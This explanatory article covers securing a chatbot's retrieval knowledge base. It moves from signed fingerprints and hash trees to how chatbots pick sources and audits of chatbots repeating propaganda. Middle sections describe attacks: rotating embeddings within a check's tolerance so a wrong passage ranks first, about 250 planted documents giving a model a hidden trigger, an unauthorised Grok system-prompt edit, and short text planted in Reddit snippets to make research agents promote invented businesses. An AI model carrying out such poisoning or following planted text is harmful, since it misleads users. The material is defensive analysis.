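When a customer asks about returns, the software checks each retrieved passage before the model reads it. It recomputes the fingerprint from the stored text, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature. The fingerprint comparison is needed because someone could attach a genuine signed record to a different passage. If either check fails, the software can leave the passage out and alert an employee.

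When the manager withdraws the page, the software has to delete the page's passages, their embeddings and any saved copies. Otherwise the chatbot may keep quoting the withdrawn page.

### A hash tree for four documents

If each page is signed separately, an intruder can delete the returns page and the signatures on all the others remain valid. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes such a deletion detectable by combining the fingerprints of all the pages into one.

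Suppose the shop has four pages: D₁ on delivery, D₂ on returns, D₃ on warranties and D₄ on opening hours. If H computes a fingerprint and "+" joins two texts end to end, the tree consists of

h₁ = H(D₁), h₂ = H(D₂), h₃ = H(D₃), h₄ = H(D₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ + h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ + h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ + h₃₄).

The manager signs the root together with a version number. The table uses short, made-up fingerprints to show what happens if someone then changes "60 days" to "14 days" on the returns page.

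| Fingerprint | With "60 days" | With "14 days" |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (delivery) | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| h₂ (returns) | b71c | 05e8 |
| h₃ (warranties) | 62d0 | 62d0 |
| h₄ (opening hours) | e415 | e415 |
| h₁₂ | 9d4b | c267 |
| h₃₄ | 18fa | 18fa |
| Root | 71ee | a8f3 |

The change alters h₂, which alters h₁₂, which alters the root. The new root does not match the one the manager signed, so the software detects the change. Deleting or adding a page would also alter the root.

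To check the returns page alone, the software needs only that page, h₁, h₃₄ and the signed root. It computes h₂ from the page, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines that with h₃₄ to get the root. For n documents, it needs about log₂ n fingerprints besides the root, or two for four documents and 20 for a million.

### What a valid signature proves

If the private key has remained secret, a matching fingerprint and a valid signature prove that nobody has changed the text since the manager approved it, but not that the text was true. If the manager carelessly approves the page with the 14-day limit, the software will protect that falsehood too. A policy that has gone out of date also keeps its valid signature until someone withdraws it.

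The proof depends on the shop's control of its keys, because someone who steals the manager's private key can sign anything in the manager's name. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring two people to sign important pages.

### Web pages that change after collection

A shop may also want its chatbot to use pages that other people control, such as a manufacturer's instructions. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how an attacker could exploit a similar arrangement in training data. They examined image datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the images. Users download whatever is at those addresses then, which may differ from what the dataset's creators saw.

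Some of the addresses pointed to expired domains. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, an attacker could have spent $60 on enough of these domains to control 0.01% of each of two datasets. If the datasets' creators had published a fingerprint of each image with its address, the downloading software could have rejected any image that had changed.

Checking fingerprints would also block harmless changes. An image's fingerprint changes when a website compresses it again, and the fingerprint of a manufacturer's instructions changes when a spelling mistake is corrected. The shop could keep using its earlier copy until an employee has compared the two versions, but if the new version corrects a dangerous error, the chatbot will repeat that error in the meantime.

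Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that fingerprints do not prevent, in which someone edits a Wikipedia page shortly before the page is copied into a dataset. The copy's fingerprint is still correct, because the software computed it from text that was already false. Waiting a few days before accepting new edits would give volunteers time to reverse false ones.

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger, a phrase that made it produce gibberish when it appeared in the prompt. The tests covered models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model,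 the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The study did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model a false fact. Doing so may well be harder, because the rest of the training text can contradict a false fact but doesn't mention an invented trigger phrase. Alber and colleagues' experiment with medical misinformation is better evidence about falsehoods.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance called *AI Data Security*. It covers data used to train and operate AI systems, so it applies to a chatbot's knowledge base. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, verifying fingerprints during storage and transfer, signing approved revisions and restricting access. They also warn about web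 datasets whose contents change after collection. The guidance does not measure how many false answers each practice prevents.

### Unsigned passages and embeddings

The manager signs a page, but the model reads passages that software cuts from it. Even an exact copy of a passage can mislead. For example, the software might separate "You can return items within 30 days" from its heading, "Orders before April 1". The manager would have to review the passages as well as the page to notice this.

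Someone who can alter the embeddings can hide the returns page or promote another one without changing a word of the signed text. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, found that none of seven common systems for storing embeddings had a built-in check for such changes, although their users can add one. Wanger's tool, VectorPin, signs the fingerprints of the text and its embedding together with the name of the model that produced the embedding. Any later change to the embedding invalidates the signature.

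VectorPin cannot help if the signer chose a misleading embedding. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied this case. Their update packages include ready-made embeddings because a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, needs about 29 minutes to compute them for 950 passages. The device can recompute the embeddings to check them, but honest results differ slightly between computers. An attacker can exploit a check that allows for these differences.

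Suppose the embedding of a customer's question is at an angle of 40° to the embedding of the returns passage and 42° to that of a passage about gift cards. The returns passage ranks first because its angle is smaller. If the check allows a deviation of 3°, the attacker can turn the gift-card embedding 3° towards the question, which reduces its angle to 39° and moves the gift-card passage into first place.

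In general, let θ₁ be the question's angle to the correct passage, θ₂ its angle to the closest other passage, and α the deviation that the check allows. The attack succeeds if

θ₂ − θ₁ < α.

A shop can therefore measure its own risk by calculating this difference for questions that customers have already asked.

An allowance of 3°, equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.9986, is less strict than it sounds because the differences between passages are often small. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested an allowance wide enough to accept nearly all honest embeddings from a compressed version of a small embedding model. Among questions for which the correct passage originally ranked first, it left 98–100% open to attack. On a Raspberry Pi, the attacker added an innocent-looking editorial note with a misleading embedding, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

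Large databases often store embeddings in compressed form, which requires an even wider allowance. In an index of 57,638 documents, every altered embedding passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targeted questions.

The remedy is to prevent the publisher from determining which embeddings are stored. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's method, the device computes its own compressed embeddings, accepts a package only if the supplied ones match, and then stores its own. Where a number is so close to a rounding boundary that computers might round it differently without any tampering, the device uses its own result. In samples on three types of computer, the method accepted every correctly computed embedding, but the language model on the same device wrote 23–31% more slowly while the check was running. A shop with an ordinary server can compute all embeddings itself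 from the signed text and let nobody else write to the index.

### Expert votes and proofs attached to answers

Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks on stored material and four defences. Two of the defences, *RAGForensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, only trace bad passages after the chatbot has given a false answer. The other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, apply to documents before anyone asks a question.

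In *D-RAG*, Andersen, Avalos and colleagues replace the single manager with a group of experts for each subject. One member proposes a document and its sources, the others compare the two, and the document enters the knowledge base if at least 70% of the group approve. The software then records the fingerprints of the document and its sources on a blockchain, a shared log in which each entry is linked to the previous one so that nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed.

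The votes and the proposer's identity are secret. The software proves only that the proposer belongs to the group. Andersen and colleagues chose this design to reduce bias, as in anonymous peer review. However, if a member proved dishonest, the group could not look up what else that person had proposed.

The experiments measured speed and how well a language model ranked documents by relevance, but not whether D-RAG stopped poisoned documents. The cryptographic part of a vote took less than 0.6 seconds with 100 members. Finding and ranking documents for a question and recording the result took two minutes with 20 participating computers and five minutes with 100, although parallel processing would be faster. These times exclude the time experts need to read the documents, which is probably the largest burden for a small organisation.

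Proof-Carrying Answers gives each passage a cryptographic code and links the answer to the passages behind it, so an investigator can trace the answer back to them. In Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk about the method, the speaker explains that it detects only tampering that happens after the system has recorded the material, not falsehoods that were already there. The speaker hoped it would stop about 58–60% of attacks and recommended further layers of defence for the rest.

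### Altered figures in government documents

An approved author can also make a false change, and false figures in government documents can cost people money. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents a defence for chatbots that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The first version, from April 2026, required a signed statement of origin for each document, favoured trusted sources during retrieval, and flagged contradictions between them. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, Patil reported that no attacks by five types of attacker succeeded, but an insider who edited existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time.

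Patil then revised the design to deal with insiders who change figures. Checking signatures does not stop them, because they can sign the altered document with their own valid key. Comparing embeddings does not catch these changes either. When Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

The revised software therefore compares the figures themselves. It extracts dollar amounts and percentages, identifies what each refers to, and looks for the same item elsewhere in the collection. If several sources give the standard deduction as $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, it blocks the new document. It also flags changes at unusual times of year, since US tax authorities normally announce new amounts in October or November.

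Patil tested the software on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax agency, with 430 altered figures. It caught all of them, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82%. But Patil altered only items that appeared in at least two places, and only 86 of the 199 distinct items in the collection did. The software would have had nothing to compare the other 113 with.

An attacker can also disguise a figure by writing it in words, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", which the software did not recognise. When Patil tried seven ways to evade the software, detection fell to 69%. Every missed attack got through because the software failed to extract the figure.

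The test for false alarms used 100 passages that contained no government figures, so it is weak evidence of how often the software would block a genuine update. If a shop extended its returns period to 60 days on one page while several other pages still listed 30, the software would probably raise an alarm. That alarm would be useful as long as an employee corrected the old pages instead of rejecting the new one.

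### Tracing a false answer to its source

Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot allowed only 14 days for returns. The shop has to find the passage responsible and anything else from the same source. RAGForensics, one of the tracing methods in Xu and colleagues' survey, again retrieves the passages behind the answer and has a language model judge whether each is poisoned. It works even if the shop kept no records of where its documents came from. Its developers reported an accuracy above 97%.

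Kapelinski and Kreutz tested RAGForensics with a small model on 1,000 passages, half of them planted with the PoisonedRAG attack. It found 96% of the planted passages but also flagged 13% of the genuine ones. RAGOrigin, the method from *Who Taught the Lie?*, combines a passage's rank, relevance and influence on the answer. It found nearly all the planted passages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the genuine ones. An employee who deletes a wrongly flagged passage may remove a shop's only correct statement of its returns policy.

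With signed records, the shop can look up the passage's fingerprint to find who supplied it. This took 79 microseconds in Kapelinski and Kreutz's tests, compared with 1.7 seconds for RAGForensics. The shop can also withdraw everything from the same supplier, which is a greater benefit than the speed, since the time saved hardly matters for one complaint. In a test with 206 documents that mixed genuine and planted passages, deleting the documents removed 618 planted passages and 672 genuine ones. Deleting by supplier removed only the 618 planted ones.

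This result assumes that the shop has recorded the right supplier and knows which one is dishonest. The researchers assigned the suppliers themselves, using labels that marked each passage as planted or genuine. If the seller had used a colleague's account, the planted pages would be recorded under the colleague's name, and withdrawing all the colleague's pages would remove genuine ones.

The lookup also requires an exact copy of the passage. When the researchers made small changes to half of the planted passages, they could trace only 50% of them, compared with 99% when the text was unchanged. The lookup can therefore fail if the shop has only the chatbot's reply or a reformatted extract. The shop can avoid this by saving the identifiers of the retrieved passages with each answer.

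That log should include every passage the model read, even those the answer doesn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that uncited passages can still shape the answer when all the documents are authentic and all the citations are genuine. The false page might be one of those uncited passages.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

The system prompt needs the same protection as the documents. On May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects.

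xAI announced that the change violated its policies and had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company did not name the person responsible, but promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised a team that would watch for problematic answers around the clock.

In an earlier incident, in February 2025, a co-founder of xAI blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Protection against outsiders would not have helped, because the employee already had access to the prompt.

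Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they cannot tell whether the published text is the one in use. Monitoring catches a bad instruction only after it has affected some answers. Mandatory review can catch it before then, but the May incident shows that review offers little protection if someone can bypass it. A shop could enforce review by having its server reject any prompt without valid signatures from two employees. This protects against insiders only if neither employee can change the server's software alone.

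## Choosing which websites a chatbot may use, 2025–2026

A shop can require two signatures for changes to its own pages and prompts, but not for changes to a manufacturer's website or a discussion forum. If its chatbot searches the web, the shop can only choose which websites the chatbot may use and how much to rely on each.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the manufacturer has recalled a kettle. With an allowlist, the chatbot may use only the sources the shop has listed, such as the manufacturer and the government's product safety office. This keeps out websites the shop has never heard of, but the chatbot will miss a recall that only an unlisted newspaper has reported. With a blocklist, the chatbot may use any source except those the shop has blocked. It can then use the newspaper's report, but it can also use a fake news site that is too new to be on the blocklist.

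A shop that can't assess thousands of websites itself can buy ratings. NewsGuard, a company whose analysts score news websites out of 100, supplies its data to AI developers, among others. The shop could exclude every site below a certain score, or rank sites by authority so that the chatbot reads the most reliable first. Unlike exclusion, ranking lets a low-ranked page supply the answer when there is no better one, but that is also when a false page does the most harm. If a search finds only one or two weak sources, the chatbot could look for independent confirmation, warn the customer or decline to answer.

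### Settings in current search tools

OpenAI's web search tool accepts up to 100 permitted domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Each entry also covers subdomains, so example.com includes help.example.com. The company's sample code for a question about a diabetes drug permits five medical and government websites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's tool has the same two types of list. Microsoft's tool uses Bing and can also use Bing Custom Search, which lets a developer choose the sites to search.

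These lists are short compared with the web. NewsGuard (2025) reports holding data on more than 35,000 news and information sources, so a shop that wanted to exclude every low-rated one would need its own software to filter the search results. A list of domains also cannot distinguish between pages on the same domain. If a manufacturer publishes recall notices and customer reviews on one domain, an entry for that domain permits both.

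A shop should also check that its list works, which is easy because OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among these addresses in 13 of 213 tests. This is only an anecdote. The number varied between runs, another user could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs.

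### Four audits with different results

The value of such lists depends on how often bad websites mislead chatbots, and audits have produced very different figures. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. For each of 15 false claims, testers asked a neutral question, asked a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and posed as someone trying to produce misinformation.

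A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on claims from the same network. Their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five matched obscure details in Pravda articles. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

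NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers false claims about many subjects in the news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies.

| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | Malicious prompts | Result |
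|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | A third | 34% repeated a falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Some prompts adapted from NewsGuard | 5% supported a falsehood |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | Probably 300 | Probably a third | 35% repeated a falsehood |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | None | About 75% debunked the claim |

The mix of prompts can account for large differences in the rates that audits report. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 20% of answers to leading ones and 75% of answers to people who want help with propaganda. An audit with equal numbers of all three would report 33%, while one without the malicious prompts would report 12.5%. Both figures would be correct, but the second is closer to what ordinary users experience.

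In March 2025, some chatbots also repeated a false claim when the prompt was not malicious. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

The results also depend on which claims are tested. A chatbot can easily find articles that debunk a famous falsehood, but perhaps none about an obscure one. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme. Their own figure might have been higher if they had tested fewer widely debunked claims.

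The audits also differed in how they scored cautious answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the false claim to a French magazine that had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it had found no official confirmation. NewsGuard's rules count a false claim repeated with only such a caveat as misinformation. NPR put partly right answers in a separate category, "muddled", and did not count them as successes. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer against a chatbot only if it confirmed the claim.

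Some of the disagreement comes from the headlines. NPR reported that chatbots did surprisingly well, with a success rate of about three-quarters. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 24% of answers to neutral and leading questions in English. These results are nearly the same, although the claims and the chatbots differed.

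### More answers and fewer refusals

In the year to NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the share of false answers from chatbots rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable websites.

The same figures imply that chatbots answered 65% of questions correctly, up from 51%. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error would do. A reader following the news may prefer the newer chatbots, but a shop may prefer the older ones for questions about product recalls.

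Comparing two single months is also unreliable, because the set of claims changes every month and some claims are harder than others. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20%, and the company's June audit found 28%. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary report a month earlier, it would have found hardly any increase.

Rankings of individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder lists August 2025 rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot, with Gemini at 16.67%. These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, which would mean Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers.

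NPR's experiment also compared chatbots with ordinary search, counting a page of search results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood without question. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often, although Google's debunked most of the claims and Bing's failed to debunk most of them. A Google spokesperson objected that many "failed" answers still offered useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

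### Subjects with few reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues contrast two explanations for the false answers. One is grooming, in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that chatbots learn them in training or find them in searches. The other is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching for it may find only the propaganda.

The researchers favour the second explanation because chatbots cited Pravda websites almost only for obscure claims. Of the 34 answers that cited them, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the researchers' own very specific prompts. None were about the three widely debunked claims. Only four answers used the Pravda links to support a falsehood. Most of the others treated the claims as unverified or disputed, but about a third presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

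NewsGuard's audit does not refute this. Only 56 of its 450 answers linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. Pravda may still have influenced some of those 95, because two of the ten chatbots never cited sources and a chatbot may use a page without citing it. But the audit cannot show that Pravda caused most of the falsehoods.

Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject. They also acknowledge that their study was small and could not rule out ordinary fabrication by the models.

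Blocking Pravda would help if its pages outranked good ones. But in a data void, blocking leaves the chatbot with no page on the subject, so it also has to abstain instead of guessing. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn chatbots about data voids and work with news organisations to fill them.

Blocking is also difficult to keep up. NewsGuard points out that Pravda keeps adding domains and that the same falsehoods remain available from the sources it copies. Pravda has about 150 websites and OpenAI's tool accepts only 100 entries, although one entry for news-pravda.com covers the many that are its subdomains. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda websites. A chatbot that cannot open Pravda may therefore still read its claims on Wikipedia.

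The French company Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot, Vibe, relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy domains. In Lin and Blachez's audit, Vibe repeated falsehoods in 38% of its answers, close to the worst result. They asked it whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Vibe debunked this false claim in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The blacklist evidently did not exclude Xinhua, at least for this question.

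Across all 11 chatbots, 33% of answers in Mandarin were false, compared with 24% in English. False answers were also more common for claims about Taiwan (35%) than about the West (20%), probably because fewer international media cover Taiwanese news. A list that works well in one language may therefore work poorly in another.

No list of websites can remove what a model learned in training. Lin and Blachez cite a study in *Nature* of a widely used training collection. It found that almost a quarter of the collection's material about Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with wording from state-coordinated media. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

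### Thirteen words on a page anyone can edit

If chatbots already rely on pages that anyone can edit, an attacker can use those pages instead of a network of 150 websites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this risk at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent is a program that plans several web searches for a question, reads the results and writes a report with citations. User-generated content is web text that the public can post or edit, such as forum comments and wiki pages.

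The researchers gave three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and canceling subscriptions. All three used Google's search results and the small model GPT-4o-mini. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages they retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. An attacker can find such pages by searching for the topic, without predicting a customer's exact question or the agent's searches.

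The researchers also examined the citations of two commercial agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content in 12.1% of cases, but OpenAI Deep Research did so in only three of 748 citations. A developer can therefore build an agent that hardly ever cites such pages, though the agent may have read some without citing them.

To simulate an attack without posting anything online, the researchers intercepted search results before they reached the open-source agents. For each topic, they chose the editable page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever that page appeared, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to its snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. In one test, they promoted Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM's report described it as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

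The attack succeeds if the search returns the altered page (E) and the report then mentions the invented name (M). The researchers saw no mentions without such a return, so

P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E).

| Agent | Altered page returned, P(E) | Name mentioned if returned, P(M given E) | Name mentioned overall, P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
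| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Overall, 22–37% of reports mentioned the invented name, which is high for one sentence on one page. Altering three pages per topic raised the share to 33–46%. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those numbers match the middle column, which counts mentions only in cases where the search returned the page.

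Greater length made the reports more likely to mention the name, at least for questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription. Once the page was returned, 15–43% of reports mentioned the name with about eight words, and 50–72% did with about 13. The topic also mattered. Co-STORM and STORM readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service but rarely an invented cryptocurrency, perhaps because the model was more sceptical about investments.

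The agents read snippets because Reddit blocks simple programs from opening its pages. In another test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The genuine comments weakened the attack, but 30–53% of the reports still mentioned the invented name when the search returned an altered thread.

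These rates apply only if the planted text survives moderation, which the researchers did not test. The snippet results also depend on the search engine displaying the planted sentence, and a real attacker cannot choose which words of a long thread appear in the snippet. However, the attacker could use fake votes to move a comment to the top of a thread, where an agent is more likely to read it.

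After the researchers released a draft, the moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised similar attacks there and changed their practices. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities, using planted text that recommended an invented compound. The search returned the altered text for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%) mentioned the compound, which is 10% of all 460. That overall rate was lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied, so the same pages came up less often.

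### Blocking, screening and comparing reports

The most direct defence is to block user-generated content. Blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, reduced the average number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent did not search for replacements. The average score of its reports, graded by a model on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

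The measured loss in quality is small, although the paper's abstract says blocking degrades the reports. The researchers suspect the score reflects how well the model writes more than which sources it uses. A customer who wants to know whether a kettle leaks after a year may need other customers' experiences, and a polished report without them could still score well. The block would also miss smaller forums and review pages not on the list.

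Fluency filters, which discard text that a language model predicts poorly, would have discarded genuine posts and kept the advertising. When the researchers used three detectors to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, the planted snippets were more predictable on average. Reversing the filter would not help much. In a random pair of one planted and one genuine snippet, the best detector would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

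A developer could instead have a language model check each snippet for manipulation. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated content and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted sentences the check would catch. It might also reject comments from honest customers who recommend a product by name.

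Comparing the finished reports did not reveal the attack either. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. The attack changes only a sentence or two, which the agent rewrites in its own style. A shop could more easily catch an invented product by checking each recommendation against its own catalogue.

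### Errors that website ratings miss

A rating describes a whole website, but a reputable site can host a false document. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented the disease as real.

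According to Futurism, the papers contained obvious references to *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*. ChatGPT once described the condition as probably made up, but a few days later it told the journal *Nature* that the condition was real.

An invented disease is a clear example of a data void, because nobody has any reason to write that it does not exist. A chatbot that looks for contradictory pages will find none, and a vote among passages would be unanimous. Limiting the chatbot to academic papers might not help if it accepts papers that no one has reviewed. A safer rule would be to let the chatbot describe a disease as real only if an established medical reference work lists it, but the chatbot would then be slow to recognise newly discovered diseases.

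Voting rules are a different case, because official information usually exists but varies by place and changes with each election. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

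About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website.

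*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a separate test by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In English, 29% of the answers to general questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Inaccurate and outdated answers, the more serious problems, made up 12%. The model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day in two answers.

A rating based on a publisher's general standards does little to prevent such errors. A trustworthy county website may still have a page with the deadline for the previous election, or the chatbot may read the wrong county's page. The chatbot would need to match the page's date and location to the voter's question. For a deadline, it could instead link to the official page for the voter's address.

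A chatbot with access to good data can still state falsehoods if it can also use bad data. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots, using addresses in every US county. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for their chatbots to receive trusted election information, but this did not prevent significant errors. An allowlist of trusted sources would have kept the chatbots from consulting other websites, though they could still have misread the trusted data.

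### The dispute over who rates sources

The main argument for having an independent rater decide which websites a chatbot may trust is that few developers can examine thousands of publishers. A rater that publishes its criteria also gives website owners something specific to dispute, whereas owners may not know that their site is on a developer's private blacklist.

American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of political bias, particularly of rating right-leaning outlets more harshly than left-leaning ones. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical. In News Over Noise's *Episode 403*, NewsGuard's Sofia Rubinson says the criteria are based on journalistic practices and that the company applies them equally to every website it rates.

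Outlets on one side might score lower on average under the same criteria because they break the rules more often, so unequal scores do not prove bias. Critics could test for bias by having people of different political views apply the published criteria to the same articles without knowing who published them. Even if their ratings agreed, people could still dispute which practices the criteria should reward.

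NewsGuard also chooses which false claims its audits test. Its prompts come from a proprietary database, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the selection is balanced. The company has a commercial interest too, since it sells data for making chatbots more reliable and publishes reports on how unreliable they are. Independent tests such as Alyukov and colleagues' are valuable for comparison, although this interest does not make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

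Governments can also influence which claims a chatbot accepts. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5% (Mediaweek, *Study*, 2026).

If the failures consist of false answers and refusals, as in NewsGuard's other audits, the Chinese chatbots gave false answers about 29% of the time and the Western ones about 23.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from refusals, which NewsGuard attributes to Chinese censorship. A refusal prevents a chatbot from stating a falsehood, but it can also keep a user from learning the truth. When asked, DeepSeek falsely confirmed that China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during an exercise in December 2025. A company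 that relied on that answer might have rerouted its shipments unnecessarily.

A shop can avoid most of this dispute because it has little need for news. It could allow only the websites of its manufacturers and the product safety office, show customers that list, and have the chatbot decline questions about politics. It would still have to decide whether to include customer reviews, which may mention a fault in a kettle before the manufacturer does but may also praise a product that does not exist.
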